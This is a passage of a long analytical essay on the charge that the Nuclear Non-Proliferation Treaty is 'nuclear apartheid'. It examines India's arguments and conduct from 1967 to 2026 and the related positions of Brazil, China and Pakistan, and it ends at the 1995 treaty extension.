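Only the treaty's members can make this argument. A state that gave up the bomb can say that it has not received what it was owed in return. India gave up nothing under the NPT, and its delegate, Trivedi, rejected the language of exchange. In a short speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), he complained that other delegations kept misunderstanding the non-aligned states. "Nobody wants any compensation," he said. They wanted all countries to stop making nuclear weapons, which he called "non-armament" to distinguish it from disarmament. A treaty on non-armament should put the same duty on every country, just as a speed limit does on every driver, and nobody would say that one driver obeys the limit in exchange for another's obedience.

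The two complaints are hard to combine. Someone who says the bargain was broken accepts that it would have been fair if kept, and so accepts, at least for a time, the two classes that the charge of arbitrary status rejects. To make both complaints consistently, critics must say that the inequality was tolerable only as a temporary arrangement. Any state that signed in 1968 expecting Article VI to lead to disarmament could take this position.

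Whether the five nuclear-weapon states have broken their Article VI pledge is a separate question of law and fact. A breach would give the other members a grievance and perhaps grounds for leaving the treaty, but it would not establish what the word "apartheid" implies, that dividing states into two classes was wrong from the start.

### Unequal security

Trivedi had made the point about alliances in 1967, in milder terms than Singh. He told the Committee that some nations might feel safe because of their military pacts, but that a treaty had to protect security equally, "for the aligned as well as the non-aligned". Indian commentators still make this argument. The Citizen's *Global Disarmament And An End To Nuclear Apartheid* accuses Japan, Germany, South Korea and Australia of relying on American weapons for protection while preaching non-proliferation to others.

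Singh overstated how much of the world has nuclear protection. He cited membership in the Organization of American States, which brings no nuclear guarantee. The area he described as stretching "from Vancouver to Vladivostok" included Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet warheads on its soil and which no nuclear-armed ally defended when Russia invaded. Most non-nuclear states have no nuclear protector. Singh also wrote that India was the only country sandwiched between two nuclear powers, but Mongolia borders only Russia and China, and it has declared itself free of nuclear weapons.

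But a weaker version of his point holds. NATO's non-nuclear members, Japan, South Korea and Australia rely on American nuclear weapons for protection, and India in 1998 had no such arrangement with anyone. The best defence of these alliances is that without them West Germany or Japan might have built their own bombs. If so, the protection is unequal but has kept the number of nuclear-armed states down.

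Singh's sharpest question was about deterrence, the idea that a state will not attack an enemy that can answer with nuclear weapons. If deterrence works in the West, he asked, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" His demand for consistency is hard to dismiss, because a British or American minister who says nuclear weapons keep the peace should be able to explain to India why they would do so in Europe but not in Asia.

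The charge is much weaker as a justification for building the bomb, since one state's weapons change the risks for all the others. Singh himself wrote that Pakistan "predictably" tested its own devices a fortnight after India. With *n* nuclear-armed states, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could fight a nuclear war: 10 pairs with five states, 36 with today's nine and 190 with twenty. Most of these pairs are harmless (nobody expects Britain to attack France), so the count doesn't measure danger, but each new arsenal adds pairs in which an accident or a misjudged crisis could kill millions. Some deterrence theorists reply that the bomb restrains states that would otherwise fight. Both sides of this debate can cite the war that India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, because it came a year after their tests but they kept it small.

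It is also not certain that deterrence has worked in the West. No nuclear war broke out between 1945 and 1998, but luck may be part of the reason, and Western governments' insistence on keeping their weapons shows only that they believe deterrence works. Singh also argued that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer for everyone.

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on non-proliferation in the Carter administration, turned the point about shared danger into a moral defence of the treaty. "NPT: The Logic of Inequality", published in *Foreign Policy* in 1985, argued that an unequal nuclear order can be justified if the alternative is more dangerous for everyone, including the states without weapons. Nye attached conditions that the states with the bomb must meet. Nye (2005) returned to these in a newspaper column during that year's Review Conference, arguing that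 the nuclear-weapon states should keep reducing the role of their weapons, start no new programmes that suggest they might use them, and remember that non-proliferation binds them too. He held that Article VI did not oblige them to disarm promptly unless this would make the world more stable, and he thought it would not while undemocratic states cheated on their legal obligations.

This is a better answer to the charge than consent, because it gives a reason that a citizen of a non-nuclear state could accept. But if the inequality is justified only when the five play down their weapons, then China's rapid build-up, or any new weapon meant for use on the battlefield, weakens their moral position. If the five behaved badly, they could still defend the ban as prudent but could no longer call it fair. That would not entitle Iran to build a bomb, since a tenth arsenal would add to the danger however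 the five behaved.

Two details of Nye's defence are open to challenge. The nuclear-weapon states themselves judge when disarmament would be stable, and they have an interest in the answer. Distrust of undemocratic states cannot justify the treaty's division, because Russia and China are among its recognised nuclear-weapon states. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Nye (2023) keeps the same general outlook. He considers abolition possible in the long term but unlikely soon among the nine nuclear-armed states, and proposes ten steps towards a "just deterrence" with less risk of war.

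### Race and empire

Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied American weapons scientists, examined how Western officials and journalists answered questions like Singh's. In "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", published in 1999, a year after the South Asian tests, he identified four stock reasons for treating the bomb as safe in Western hands and dangerous elsewhere: poor countries cannot afford it, deterrence between them would be unstable, they lack the technical skill to keep it safe, and their leaders are too impulsive or fanatical to be trusted.

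Gusterson answered that each reason also counts against the countries whose experts give it. The United States built its arsenal while many of its citizens were poor, and it has had nuclear accidents too. Cold War missiles in Europe could reach their targets within minutes, as missiles in South Asia can. He called the experts' way of thinking "nuclear orientalism", after Edward Said's account of how Europeans had imagined the East as irrational and in need of control.

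Gusterson's argument is persuasive as a criticism of how people talk, but it leaves room for real differences between particular governments. Someone can worry about a specific country's command system, or about a leader who threatens neighbours, without believing anything about Asians in general. Gusterson's evidence counts against people who don't give specific reasons like these.

The treaty does not divide states by race. China is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, while Sweden, Canada, Italy and West Germany, all of which could have built bombs, had to renounce them. Shaker's account of the talks shows that Soviet negotiators worried a great deal about West Germany gaining access to nuclear weapons. Resentment of the draft also extended beyond former colonies to France, an imperial power with its own bomb. Norman Dombey's article in *New Left Review* quotes a note in which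 the French embassy in Washington said that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over the non-nuclear nations.

Even so, people who had lived under colonial rule had reason to find the treaty familiar. In March 1967 India's foreign minister told the Parliament of India (1967) that the NPT should not be "a discriminatory or an unequal treaty". "Unequal treaty" is the usual name for the agreements that Western powers forced on China and Japan in the nineteenth century. The argument from race holds for some of the talk about who can be trusted with the bomb, and perhaps for how governments treat particular offenders, but it does not explain the treaty's 1967 cutoff for nuclear-weapon states.

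The political scientist Shampa Biswas gave the fullest assessment of this part of the charge in "'Nuclear Apartheid' as Political Position" (2001). She agreed that racial exclusion runs through world politics and that Indians were entitled to say so, but she objected to how Vajpayee's party, the Hindu nationalist BJP, used the charge. She argued that by presenting India as one people wronged by the white world, the party could rally the nation behind the bomb and draw attention away from its own exclusion of others, especially India's Muslims.

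Hamidi reports that Biswas also objected to the language of race because it is used to claim democratic entitlements for states while ignoring the "fundamentally undemocratic character of nuclear weapons". A handful of people can launch them, and the millions who would die have no say in the decision. An Indian villager also does not become equal to an American when their governments have the same weapons. In a later book, Biswas added that the bomb has done little for the poor in India, Pakistan or North Korea.

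### Where the comparison with South Africa fails

Apartheid was the system of white minority rule in South Africa from 1948 to the early 1990s. The law classified people by race and denied the black majority the vote, most of the land and freedom of movement. The NPT resembles apartheid in that its categories are fixed and the favoured minority can block reform. India cannot qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967, much as South Africans could not change their ancestry.

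The treaty differs from apartheid more than it resembles it. States agreed to join the NPT and can withdraw on three months' notice, while black South Africans never agreed to apartheid and could not opt out. Apartheid wronged human beings, whereas the NPT classifies governments, some of which treat their own people badly. The ban on acquiring nuclear weapons also benefits the states it restricts. Argentina and Brazil are each safer because the other has promised not to build a bomb, but black South Africans gained nothing from their neighbours also being denied the vote.

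The most important difference between apartheid and the treaty is what the excluded are denied. South Africa ended apartheid by giving everyone the vote, and one person's vote doesn't make anyone else less safe. Giving every state a nuclear arsenal would also treat them equally, but hardly anyone would consider that liberation.

South Africa's own delegation nevertheless described the treaty regime as a form of nuclear apartheid at the close of the 2015 Review Conference, according to Lennane's *How We Can Overcome Nuclear Apartheid*. Lennane thinks the American civil rights struggle of the 1950s and 1960s is in many ways a better comparison. It more closely fits the complaint that the treaty's bargain has been broken, because American campaigners were demanding rights that their constitution already promised them.

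### Two opposite remedies

Singh offered a choice between "universal, nondiscriminatory disarmament" and "equal security for the entire world". Under the first, no state would have nuclear weapons. The second is vaguer and could mean security guarantees for every state, but Singh was defending a government that had just tested nuclear bombs. In that context, it meant that India could have nuclear weapons, as the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states did.

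Gusterson separated three positions: exclusion, under which some states may have the bomb and others may not; participation, under which all may; and renunciation, under which none may. Participation and renunciation would both end the inequality, so the charge of apartheid is not a reason to prefer one over the other. Only the broken-bargain complaint favours renunciation specifically, because the treaty's members were promised progress towards disarmament. A critic who shows that exclusion is unfair must still choose between the other two, and that choice depends on whether nuclear weapons make the world safer.

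Singh and Nye agree more than their titles suggest. Both would most prefer a world without nuclear weapons, at least as a distant goal. As a second choice, Nye prefers a few nuclear-armed states to many, while Singh would rather India have nuclear weapons than accept a world in which only other states have them.

Even Singh, who defended India's bomb and acknowledged Pakistan's, did not urge Bangladesh or Indonesia to build one, although his premise about equal security applies to them as well. Hamidi concludes that the charge, as states use it, is more about status than justice, and points out that India and Pakistan have both sought recognition as nuclear-weapon states. Such recognition would move them into the upper class and leave the other 180 or so states where they are.

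## Why did India refuse the treaty, and did its conduct match its argument?

India said publicly that it stayed out of the NPT because the treaty discriminated between states and let existing arsenals grow. Government notes from April 1968 show that officials planned to repeat that argument whatever improvements other states proposed, because they wanted to keep open the option of building a bomb. India exploded its first nuclear device six years later.

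### What ministers told parliament

India was open about its interest in its own security. On 27 March 1967 the foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told the lower house of parliament that India would sign a treaty that met the UN's five principles (Lok Sabha, 1967). When members questioned him, he added that the "paramount consideration" would be the country's security. India was non-aligned, so no military pact protected it, and it faced a "continuing menace" from China.

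Several members wanted him to go further. Bal Raj Madhok asked for an assurance that the government would not limit India's options while China armed itself. Ram Manohar Lohia, a socialist, said in Hindi that the nuclear powers were Brahmins and everyone else *bhangis*, the caste of sweepers and latrine cleaners. He would accept a treaty that abolished all nuclear weapons, or else freedom for every country to build them, but not a treaty that preserved this hierarchy. Jaswant Singh presented much the same choice in his 1998 essay.

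Chagla replied that India belonged to "an intermediate caste" because it could explode a bomb and had decided not to. This was accurate, but it fit poorly with India's complaint about inequality, since it placed India above most of the states that shared the complaint.

India set out its formal objections when the treaty reached the UN General Assembly in spring 1968. According to IDSA's summary, India argued that the treaty departed from the UN's principles, put inspectors only in non-nuclear states, restricted only those states' peaceful explosions, and set no date for ending the growth of arsenals or for destroying them. India dismissed the disarmament article as an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Mexico's ambassador had used the phrase "imperfect obligation" when he proposed the article.

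### The notes of April 1968

As India prepared for that debate, its officials wrote three notes on how to present the refusal. A. Vinod Kumar published extracts from them in the 2020 IDSA study.

M. A. Husain, India's delegate in Geneva, wrote the first on 11 April. He assumed the government would probably stand by its decision not to sign. He advised that India should repeat the objections it had made in Geneva but propose no amendments, since that might imply a commitment to sign. It should not lead the opposition, because that would needlessly offend Washington and Moscow. It should mention France's absence from the talks only lightly, to preserve the chance of French nuclear assistance later.

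Husain also warned that if India overplayed the Chinese threat, the nuclear powers might respond with better security guarantees, and Indians who wanted a bomb would press their demand harder. A year earlier L. K. Jha, the prime minister's secretary, had toured Moscow, Washington and London to seek such guarantees. Vinod Kumar infers from Husain's advice that India was keen to avoid guarantees. That may be true of April 1968, but it doesn't show that Jha's mission was insincere, because the government could have changed its mind in the meantime.

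Husain acknowledged that India's public case was weak. Most delegations saw the treaty as a way to stop the spread of weapons, and he thought it would be "difficult to justify" putting disarmament measures into it. He thought India should keep up the argument about vertical proliferation anyway, to "justify our decision not to sign NPT".

The Secretaries Committee, made up of India's most senior civil servants, discussed his advice and issued instructions on 18 April. The delegation was to vote for any proposal that improved the disarmament provisions, but say that the proposal did not go far enough, to protect India's decision not to sign. It was not to mention Pakistan. It was to call for equal safeguards, though not "to the extent of embarrassing USSR".

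P. N. Haksar, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's secretary, consolidated these papers on 20 April. He began his covering note by saying that India had to judge the treaty, like other political events, "in terms of our interests". The instructions referred to keeping India's options open and to a right to possess nuclear weapons, while repeating that its programme was peaceful. The delegation was instructed to abstain, which it did in June, and not to lead any move for delay.

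Vinod Kumar concludes that India had decided to reject the treaty before the superpowers presented their joint draft in March 1968. The extracts don't quite prove this, because Husain was writing a month after the draft appeared and his words show only that India had decided by then. They also don't show that India had decided to build a bomb. Husain worried about encouraging the Indians who were demanding one, which an official who wanted a bomb would hardly have done.

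### Does the motive spoil the argument?

The notes do not weaken the argument about the treaty's text. Article II binds only non-nuclear-weapon states, no matter who points this out, and Sweden made the same criticism while supporting the treaty. The superpowers also had interests to protect, and that alone does not refute their case for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

Husain's private doubt damages India's case more than his tactics do, because it concerns the substance of the argument. If the treaty's only purpose was to stop the bomb from spreading, India was criticising it for not doing something else. But in 1965 the General Assembly had asked for a balanced treaty that would be a step towards disarmament, and both superpowers had voted for that resolution. India was therefore entitled to judge the draft by those terms, even if its own delegate found this hard to argue.

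The notes do weaken every claim that depends on India's word. Chagla's promise to sign a fair treaty may have been honest in March 1967. Six months later Trivedi proposed a ban on all new production, which would have stopped India from building a bomb too. By April 1968 the promise meant little, because senior officials had agreed to call any improvement to the treaty inadequate.

### The explosion of 1974

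On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. Its yield was about 12 kilotons, somewhat less than that of the Hiroshima bomb. Two hours later India's foreign secretary, Kewal Singh, told the American chargé d'affaires that it was a peaceful experiment, meant for uses such as mining and earth moving. The chargé replied that his government did not think anyone could tell a peaceful explosion from a military one (Sarkar 2012, *India's Nuclear Limbo as a Normative Challenge to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*). Husain had privately written much the same in 1968.

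The test broke no treaty that India had joined. The partial test ban of 1963 allowed underground explosions, and India was outside the NPT. But in the American view, the test broke a contract. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water, and India had promised both countries to use what they sold it only for peaceful purposes. Washington had warned India in November 1970 that it would not count an explosive as a peaceful use.

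India answered that a peaceful explosive met the condition. Raja Ramanna, one of the scientists behind the device, gave up this defence in 1997, when he told an Indian news agency that "the test was not all that peaceful" (quoted in Weiss, 2010, *India and the NPT*).

India's conduct after the test is better evidence of its sincerity. In a secret assessment ten days after the test, NATO estimated that India could make a weapon within six to twelve months. But India did not rush to build an arsenal. It began its guided-missile programme in 1983, and Sarkar dates the decision to start a weapons programme to about 1988 or 1989. She argues that this restraint challenged a basic assumption of Western policy, that any country able to build nuclear weapons will do so.

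The restraint may have been partial. Weiss reports that as early as 1981, Indian scientists made the plutonium core for at least one of the devices tested in 1998. His source, a talk at a Stanford seminar, is weak evidence, but an Indian journalist wrote in 1981 that a team was preparing 12 kilograms of plutonium for an explosive core. If both accounts are right, scientists kept working while politicians put off a decision.

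India lost most of its foreign nuclear trade because of the test. Governments that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) to coordinate their controls. In 1978 the US Congress made American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states conditional on comprehensive safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material. India refused these safeguards and lost its supply of American reactor fuel. The NSG adopted the same condition in the early 1990s. This condition was much stricter than Article III of the NPT, which requires safeguards only on the material involved in a sale.

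### A disarmament plan, a court brief and five tests

In June 1988 Rajiv Gandhi, Indira Gandhi's son and by then prime minister, proposed to the General Assembly that the world eliminate nuclear weapons in stages by 2010. Nothing came of the plan. Weiss calls it "a deft counter" to the pressure on India to sign the NPT or accept comprehensive safeguards. If Sarkar's dating is right, India decided to build weapons at about the same time. Wanting a world without nuclear weapons is consistent with building them when others refuse to give theirs up, but after deciding to build them India could no longer claim to be setting an example.

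The parties extended the NPT indefinitely in May 1995, so India could no longer hope that the two classes would lapse with the treaty. China tested a nuclear weapon four days later. The next month India submitted a brief to the International Court of Justice, which was considering whether international law permits nuclear weapons. India argued that their use was illegal in all circumstances. It said that even a reply to a nuclear attack would be unlawful, because it would kill civilians and contaminate neutral countries. India also argued that if use was illegal, no state could lawfully make the weapons either.

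Three years later India had tested more nuclear weapons. It adopted a policy of no first use, under which it would use them only in retaliation. The policy is more cautious than most, but it still depends on threatening nuclear retaliation, which India's brief had called illegal.

India also reversed itself on a test ban. In 1954 it called for an end to nuclear testing, and in 1993 it co-sponsored the resolution that led to talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In 1996 it rejected the finished text because the treaty contained no timetable for disarmament. The talks were held in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body that decides by consensus, so India could block the text there. The treaty's supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. India can still help keep the treaty from entering into force because it is one of the countries that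 must ratify it first.

India had a respectable case for refusing the test ban in 1996. The five nuclear-weapon states had carried out about two thousand tests between them and India only one, so a ban would have left them with proven designs and India without. But India rejected the ban because it lacked a timetable for abolition, which Trivedi had not insisted on in 1967 when he asked for a halt to production. India's position most likely changed because its weapon designers now needed to test. According to Weiss, supporters of the bomb feared that the ban would soon make testing politically impossible.

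India tested five devices in May 1998 and then announced a voluntary moratorium. Pakistan followed with its own tests. The Security Council called on both countries to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states, and neither did. The United States began to loosen its sanctions almost at once and lifted the rest soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

### How India gained nuclear trade outside the treaty

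By 2005 India wanted foreign uranium and reactors. The United States wanted access to the Indian market and a partner against China, and Ghoshroy (2016), in *Taking stock*, argues that these aims mattered more to Washington than non-proliferation did. The two governments had to remove several legal barriers in turn:

1. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the outline of a deal. India would separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civil plants to IAEA inspectors. In return, the United States would work to restore nuclear trade.
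2. In 2006 Congress changed American law so that India could receive nuclear exports without accepting comprehensive safeguards.
3. In 2007 the two governments settled the text of a "123 agreement", named after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that governs nuclear cooperation with other countries.
4. In 2008 India and the IAEA agreed on safeguards for the plants that India listed as civil.
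5. In September 2008 the NSG exempted India from its rule on comprehensive safeguards. It decides by consensus, so every member had to consent, and the United States pressed the reluctant ones.
6. Congress then approved the 123 agreement, and American companies could sell to India.

India kept its weapons, and it alone decides which of its future plants count as civil. Its breeder reactor programme, which can produce large amounts of plutonium, stayed outside the inspections. India can also resume testing, although Weiss thinks another test would almost certainly end the cooperation.

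The deal could also help India's weapons programme even if no imported uranium went into a bomb. India has only modest uranium reserves, and before 2008 its power reactors and weapons programme both used them. Once it could import fuel for the reactors, it could keep all its own uranium for weapons. It is hard to tell how far India has done so. Ghoshroy gave estimates of 110 to 120 Indian warheads in 2016 but cautioned that nobody could verify them.

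The civil benefits came slowly. India signed cooperation agreements with Canada, France, Britain, South Korea and Japan, and arranged to buy uranium from Canada and Australia. Yet by early 2016 no American company had sold it a reactor, partly because a 2010 Indian law could make suppliers pay for an accident. India's nuclear capacity had grown from 3.3 to 4.8 gigawatts in ten years, against a target of 20 by 2020.

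### What the exemption did to India's critique

The table compares India's position before and after the exemption with those of Brazil, a non-nuclear-weapon state, and China, a nuclear-weapon state.

| | Brazil | China | India before 2008 | India since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Banned by Article II | No ban | No ban, as a non-party | No ban, as a non-party |
| Inspection | All nuclear material | Plants it offers | A few particular plants | Plants it lists as civil |
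| Civil nuclear imports | Allowed | Allowed | Very limited | Allowed |
| Veto over treaty amendments | Only while on the IAEA Board | Permanent | None | None |

The trade ban was the main restriction India could fairly complain about as a non-party, and the exemption lifted it for India alone. NSG members insisted that this set no precedent, and Barack Obama reportedly refused Pakistan the same deal in 2015.

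Brazil gave up the bomb and accepted inspection of all its nuclear material in return for benefits that included access to civil technology. India now has that access without doing either. Ghoshroy wrote that India had become a beneficiary of "the mother of all double standards". He was partisan, having advised the groups lobbying against the deal, but the comparison with Brazil is hard to rebut.

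Indians disagreed about how the deal affected nuclear apartheid. *The search for a scientific temper* (2010), a study of India's nuclear policy and postcolonial identity, cites a 2008 headline in *The Hindu*, "Accord will help end nuclear apartheid", and a 2005 article by the journalist Praful Bidwai, "Sanctifying atomic apartheid". Each title describes part of the result, since the deal ended India's exclusion from nuclear trade but left the treaty's two classes in place.

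A better defence of the exemption is that it rewarded India's conduct. Unlike North Korea, India had not cheated on the treaty, because it had never signed it. In 2014 it brought into force an additional protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information about its civil programme. Anyone who objects to ranking states by whether they tested before 1967 should welcome a rule based on behaviour. But the NSG exempted only India, by name, and set no general test that Pakistan or Israel could try to pass.

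The United States also promised to help India join the NSG, which suppliers had formed because of India's nuclear test. As a member, India would have a say in the export rules for other countries.

### Weiss's charge and the Indian reply

Weiss accuses India of a "dual track" policy of building weapons while denouncing the treaty as discriminatory and calling for disarmament. He traces the policy to the 1940s. In 1948 Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister, said he wanted atomic energy for peaceful purposes, but that no "pious sentiments" would stop the nation from using it otherwise if it had to. Ramanna recalled Homi Bhabha, who founded the nuclear programme, telling him that India should "first prove ourselves and then talk of Gandhi".

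As an aide to Senator John Glenn, Weiss had helped to write the 1978 law that cut off India's fuel, so he was not a neutral observer. But he published his criticism in the journal of an Indian defence institute, and he called India's criticism of the nuclear-weapon states "trenchant". He wanted India, which favoured timetables, to set one for itself by naming a date on which it would permanently stop testing and producing plutonium for weapons.

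Jaswant Singh, then foreign minister, had already given India's main reply in May 2000, when he told parliament that India's policies were "consistent with the key provisions of NPT that apply to nuclear weapon states". He meant that India put safeguards on its nuclear exports, supported negotiations on disarmament and did not pass weapons to others. According to NDTV, Amandeep Singh Gill, India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, similarly told the UN in 2017 that India abided by the treaty's objectives without being a party to it.

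In his reply, Singh judged India only by the lighter duties of the nuclear-weapon states. India fails completely under Article II, which would apply to it if it joined the treaty. Singh had to assume that India belonged in the treaty's upper class to defend its record, so he relied on the division that India had condemned for thirty years.

Weiss answered that India fell short of even the standard Singh had chosen. The five had given up testing, at least four of them had stopped making plutonium for weapons, and they were no longer in an arms race. The comparison was fair in 2010 but is much weaker today. China has been enlarging its arsenal quickly, and Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023. The United States and China have never ratified it.

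Weiss's charge accurately describes what India did, but it is less convincing as an account of a plan that ran from Nehru to the 1998 tests. The evidence for such a plan is a conditional remark by Nehru and a remark that someone recalled Bhabha making. India mostly hedged, and the notes of 1968 and the long pause after 1974 suggest that its governments kept putting off the choice. The plainest case of deception is India's description of its 1974 explosion as "peaceful", which one of the device's makers later disowned.

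### The ban treaty and India's position today

In 2017 a large group of non-nuclear states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans all its parties from having nuclear weapons. It has no cut-off date that favours states with older arsenals, so it meets India's demand for a non-discriminatory treaty. India took no part in the negotiations and has not joined.

On 30 October 2025, India said that the ban treaty did not bind it (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING)*, 2025). It wanted a step-by-step process and talks on a comprehensive convention in the Conference on Disarmament.

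India has a serious reason to stay out of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so India would be disarming alone while China and Pakistan kept their weapons. India and Pakistan fought a brief war in May 2025, and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reports that each fired ballistic missiles at the other. But the five nuclear-weapon states also say they cannot disarm while their rivals keep their weapons, and India did not accept that excuse in 1967.

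The Conference on Disarmament, India's preferred forum, is also unpromising. *Statement by India* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2026), delivered there in February, acknowledges that the body has been unable to begin substantive negotiations for many years. Any member can block a convention, as India blocked the test ban in 1996.

India told the UN in October 2025 that there was "no question" of its joining the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state. It called itself a "responsible nuclear-weapon State" and said that this was not "a status for others to grant". Vajpayee had used the latter phrase in parliament two weeks after the 1998 tests. India defended its refusal more modestly in 2014, when it voted with Israel and North Korea against a call to join the treaty. It said then that nuclear weapons would remain integral to its security "pending non-discriminatory and global nuclear disarmament"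 (Rediff, 2014). India still supports such disarmament, but its 2025 statement puts more emphasis on its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

The October 2025 statement also shows how far India has moved from its court brief of thirty years earlier. India said it would abstain on a resolution about the ethics of nuclear weapons because states must weigh questions of immorality against their responsibility for their own security. It added that its doctrine of minimum deterrence and no first use "achieves this very balance".

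Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, gave India's most recent statement at the UN on 19 October 2026. According to IANS's *India offers to put no-first-use of nuclear weapons commitment into multilateral legal* (2026), he called again for "universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable" disarmament. He also offered to write into a binding international agreement India's promises never to use nuclear weapons first and never to use them against non-nuclear-weapon states. He said such assurances should relieve those states' sense of insecurity. When India was itself a non-nuclear state, Trivedi told the nuclear powers that assurances were not the same as security.

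## Which other states made the charge, and what did they gain by it?

Brazil, China, Pakistan and Iran have all accused the NPT, or the states that benefit most from it, of making a hierarchy among states permanent, but they acted on the complaint differently. Brazil stayed outside the treaty for thirty years, then joined without having built a bomb. China kept its arsenal when it joined. Pakistan built a bomb because India had one. Iran has made the complaint while remaining a party to the treaty, which it joined in 1970.

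### Brazil and the "freezing" of power

João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a former foreign minister, represented Brazil at the UN around 1970. India's delegates had mostly compared the duties that the treaty placed on each class of state. Araújo Castro made the broader accusation that the superpowers were "freezing" the world's distribution of power while it still suited them. He objected that the NPT treated strong states as responsible and weak ones as irresponsible, which he thought history contradicted.

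*The Road to Prohibition* (Egeland, 2017), an Oxford thesis on disarmament diplomacy, describes how Araújo Castro also attacked the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on their missiles. In a 1972 article, he called the talks a deceitful attempt to create a "directorate" in charge of an unequal world. Brazil's delegation had told the UN the previous October that history did not support a permanent division between a few powerful states and others "condemned to the role of spectators or protégés of power".

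States that expect to become more powerful have the most reason to make this complaint. Brazil was large and its economy was growing fast, so it stood to lose more from a permanent ranking than a small state like Fiji did. The complaint is accurate about the treaty, whose two classes are fixed, but later events have weakened it as a claim about power in general. Japan and West Germany became major economic powers without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union collapsed despite having tens of thousands of them.

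For a time Brazil did not rule out building a bomb, and its armed forces ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. According to Egeland, Brazil had apparently shelved any plan for a bomb by 1988. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. In 1998 Brazil joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, although the treaty's text had not changed since Brazil abstained on it in 1968.

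Egeland reports that Argentina and Brazil still objected to the treaty's discrimination but had decided they could do more for disarmament from inside. They may well have been sincere, though any government that accepts terms it has denounced for thirty years needs to give a reason of this kind. Egeland also mentions the easing of rivalry in the region, which explains the timing better. Once Argentina had renounced the bomb, Brazil had no dangerous neighbour to justify keeping its own nuclear option, while India still had one in China.

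### China joins with its arsenal

In the 1960s China denounced the NPT as a fraud meant to preserve the two superpowers' nuclear monopoly. This protest did not earn China its privileged status under the treaty. China already had the bomb and met the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state, so it only had to join to take up that status, which it did in 1992.

Before China and France joined the treaty in 1992, the non-aligned states criticised them much less than they criticised the three nuclear powers already in it, although Chinese and French bombs were just as dangerous. Egeland argues that this was because the treaty gave those three a legal superiority that only serious disarmament could justify, while China and France were merely stronger. A simpler explanation is that China and France had not signed the treaty's promise to pursue disarmament, so critics could not accuse them of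 breaking it.

China still sometimes talks like a critic of unequal responsibility. At the 2026 Review Conference its disarmament director, Sun Xiaobo, accused "one certain country", plainly the United States, of trying to shift its "special and primary responsibilities" onto others. But *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) also reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft outcome document. China sided with the United States when non-nuclear states asked for commitments from all five.

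### Pakistan and its neighbour

Pakistan voted for the treaty in the General Assembly in 1968 but did not sign it, because India would not. It later offered several times to join if India joined at the same time. Pakistan risked little by offering this, since it could count on India to refuse, but the offers suggest that it cared less about the privileges of Britain or France than about being unarmed next to India.

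India's 1974 explosion made that fear urgent. *Nearing a Fork in the Road* (Graham and Shaw, 1998) quotes a warning that the American ambassador, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, gave Indira Gandhi afterwards. He told her that India had been the dominant power in South Asia, but that within a decade some Pakistani general might announce that he had four nuclear weapons and wanted Kashmir. Graham and Shaw conclude that Pakistan's own tests in 1998 created a strategic parity, which India denied, and partly offset India's large advantage in conventional forces.

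Pakistan therefore got much of what it wanted from India, but it did not get India's later exemption from the nuclear trade rules. Since 2009 it has also used the consensus rule in the Conference on Disarmament to hold up talks on ending the production of bomb material. Its complaint, much like Brazil's, is that a halt would freeze India's lead in stocks. India itself had asked the superpowers for a halt in 1967.

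### The 1995 extension

The non-nuclear states inside the treaty had one fixed occasion to bargain. Article X required the parties to decide, after twenty-five years, how long the treaty would continue. They could extend it for a single fixed period, after which the ban on new arsenals would lapse. They could extend it indefinitely, which would make both the ban and the two classes of state permanent. Or they could extend it for successive fixed periods, which would keep the ban and give the non-nuclear states a regular occasion to ask what the five nuclear states had done about disarmament.

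The nuclear-weapon states and most of their allies wanted indefinite extension without conditions. Indonesia warned that this would "ratify inequality in international relations once and for all". Indonesia and a small group of other non-aligned states proposed successive periods of twenty-five years, which would have brought the question back in 2020.

The non-aligned states were in a weak position because the treaty also protected them from one another. A threat to let it lapse was hard to believe, since they would have been among the first to suffer. Egeland recounts that several West African governments were greatly alarmed when a Nigerian representative hinted that Nigeria might consider nuclear weapons.

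The United States also campaigned hard. Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, and Shaw describe a worldwide campaign that appealed to each country's security interests. Egeland cites several reports of arm-twisting and economic coercion. The two accounts could each be true of different countries.

By the last week, more than a hundred parties, a majority, had co-sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. The holdouts could no longer stop it, but they could force a vote. The United States badly wanted to avoid one, because a treaty extended over the objections of a large minority would have carried less authority with those states. South Africa, a year into majority rule and the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them, helped persuade the hardliners to accept the extension. (Twenty years later, its delegation called the non-proliferation regime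 a form of nuclear apartheid.) The parties adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May 1995, together with three other texts.

| Text | What it offered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
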